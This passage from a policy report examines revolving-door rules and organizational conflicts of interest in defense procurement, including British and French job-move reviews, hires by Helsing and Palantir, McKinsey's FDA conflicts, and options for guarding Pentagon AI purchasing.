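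The rules themselves stayed the same, although the government has asked the commission to review the rules for officials, according to the Institute for Government's *Jobs after government*. The most senior civil servants should wait three months before taking outside work and may not lobby for two years. Former ministers who seriously break the ministerial code are now expected to give up their severance pay, but no law requires it. The Ministry of Defence still reviews military personnel's job moves itself, so the reform changed little in the cases closest to defense AI.

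Prospect's *The defence industry's revolving door* (2026) reviewed almost a decade of filings and found more than 120 applications by former officers, officials and politicians to join companies in the defense sector. BAE Systems had hired 18 of the applicants and Palantir six. BAE said it hires on merit and follows the appointment rules.

In the last three financial years the ministry reviewed 106 requests, approved them all, some with conditions, and recorded no breaches. The approval rate doesn't prove that reviews are lax, because people may not bother to apply for jobs they expect the ministry to refuse. The lack of recorded breaches is weak evidence of compliance, because the ministry has little power to investigate or punish them. The Times reported in 2025 that a former brigadier had attended meetings with the arms company Elbit Systems about a British contract within weeks of leaving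 the army, despite a cooling-off condition. Prospect quotes no response from Elbit.

A special adviser left the Ministry of Defence in August 2023 and that November became director of strategic engagement at Helsing, a German company that makes AI software and drones for the military. In February 2024 the former adviser returned to the ministry with Helsing for a meeting listed in the official record as "routine industry engagement". Helsing hopes to sell drones to Britain and opened a factory in Plymouth in November 2025.

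Prospect found no evidence that anyone broke the rules, and Helsing did not respond to its questions. The timeline shows only a tie. Evidence of influence would be minutes showing that the company asked for something at the February meeting, along with a later change in what the ministry did. In the United States, a senior Pentagon appointee who asked the department for official action on an employer's behalf six months after leaving would probably have broken the one-year contact ban. Attending a general briefing might have been legal there too.

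Palantir's hires include Leo Docherty, a former armed forces minister. ACOBA saw "a reasonable concern" that the job overlapped with his old one and approved it on the condition that he not deal with the British government on Palantir's behalf for two years after leaving office. In September 2025 his former ministry announced a £1.5 billion partnership with the company. Prospect reports no breach by Docherty and quotes no comment from him or Palantir. The condition would not stop him from advising Palantir privately, but anyone can read it and compare it with his conduct, which the public can't do with the Pentagon's opinion letters.

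Chris Cole, who runs the campaign group Drone Wars UK, wants lobbying bans of at least five years because the run-up to a contract can take that long. That argument is weaker for AI software, which the Pentagon now tries to buy in months.

France has gone further by making the review binding. Since 2020, its High Authority for Transparency in Public Life has reviewed the job moves of ministers and top officials for three years after they leave. It can forbid a job or attach conditions, and officials who ignore it risk losing part of their pensions. In 2022 it barred a former digital minister from taking a board seat at the technology company Atos. French military officers mostly go through a separate commission that advises the armed forces minister, so the defense ministry largely reviews its own people, as in Britain.

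### Consultants who work for both sides

McKinsey, the management consultancy, advised the FDA while advising opioid makers that the agency regulates. In April 2022, a House committee reported that at least 22 McKinsey consultants had worked for both the FDA and opioid companies on related subjects, some of them at the same time. McKinsey said its FDA work dealt with the agency's organization and operations, not with particular drugs. The committee's findings led to a new law, according to FedScoop's *Senators sound alarm on unaddressed conflicts of interest in government contracting provision*. In December 2024, McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million to settle federal investigations into its work for Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin. The settlement also covered allegations that McKinsey had not told the FDA about its conflicts of interest.

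US purchasing rules call this an organizational conflict of interest, meaning that a contractor's other business could bias its advice to the government or give it an unfair advantage. There are three usual kinds:

- **Biased ground rules:** a company helps write the requirements for a contract it wants to win.
- **Impaired objectivity:** a company evaluates its own product or a client's.
- **Unequal access to information:** a company learns a competitor's secrets through government work.

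All three could occur in defense AI. A consultancy might help the Army set accuracy targets for prediction software while advising a company that sells such software.

Congress passed the Preventing Organizational Conflicts of Interest in Federal Acquisition Act in December 2022 and gave officials 18 months to update the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main purchasing rulebook. Officials missed the June 2024 deadline and published a proposal in January 2025 (Federal Register (2025)). It included new definitions, worked examples and standard contract clauses, according to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*. An earlier attempt, from 2011, had remained unfinished for a decade before officials withdrew it.

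Since then the Trump administration has begun rewriting the whole rulebook. An update to its ethics chapter left out the January 2025 proposal, according to Fox Rothschild's *Revolutionary FAR Overhaul*. On July 20, 2026, two Democratic and two Republican senators asked for a timeline (Peters, Grassley and colleagues (2026)). That September, officials proposed a new version of the chapter containing the existing conflict rules but gave no date for final rules, as the law firm Wiley noted in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*. It is therefore too early to tell whether the McKinsey law works.

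Even if officials finished the rule, it would cover only part of defense AI. It applies to companies that sell to the government, so it would not cover an advisory firm with no federal contracts, which would include WestExec if all its clients were private. Other transaction agreements are also exempt from federal acquisition rules, so the Pentagon would have to write the same protections into each agreement.

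Sarbanes-Oxley offers a simpler model for the auditors that six AI companies have agreed to hire under the White House accord. The act bars accounting firms from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. The accord's minimum standards could likewise bar firms of former officials from auditing the AI companies they advise on Pentagon sales. The main drawback would be a smaller pool of auditors.

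### What would fit the Pentagon?

Researchers could study patents and drug panels because the decisions were public. The Pentagon's equivalents are evaluators' scores for companies' pitches and testers' reports, many of which are classified or commercially confidential. An inspector general could still compare the score an evaluator gave to a future employer with the scores that colleagues gave to the same pitch. But a 15 percent bias that is detectable in a million patent applications could easily go undetected in a few hundred pitches, so a finding of no bias would be weak evidence that evaluators were impartial.

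Bans on joining particular employers suit defense less well than banking because defense has one dominant customer. A bank examiner's inside knowledge is mostly about one bank, so barring the examiner from working there deals with most of the problem. A Pentagon official knows how the department makes decisions, which is valuable to every supplier. If the official can't join Anduril, a competitor will pay for the same knowledge. Limits on contacting the Pentagon, together with a Canadian-style log of calls to senior officials, suit this market better. A ban on joining one company would still be useful for someone who has tested that company's weapon or read its confidential bid.

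Long bans would put off mid-career engineers more than retiring generals, so they would hurt the Pentagon most in areas where few people understand the technology. Having contractors report their payments would drive away fewer engineers, who would lose some privacy but could still take the jobs.

The FDA's drug advisory panels include an industry representative who can speak but not vote, which lets the agency hear from people with conflicts of interest without giving them a say in the result. By contrast, Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey are leading the Project Meridian study. Under an FDA-style arrangement, they would explain what their companies can build and how fast, and people without a stake in the outcome would write the recommendations. The Pentagon would need to find enough such people, which could be hard because many of the engineers who know autonomous weapons best have worked for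 Anduril or one of its competitors.
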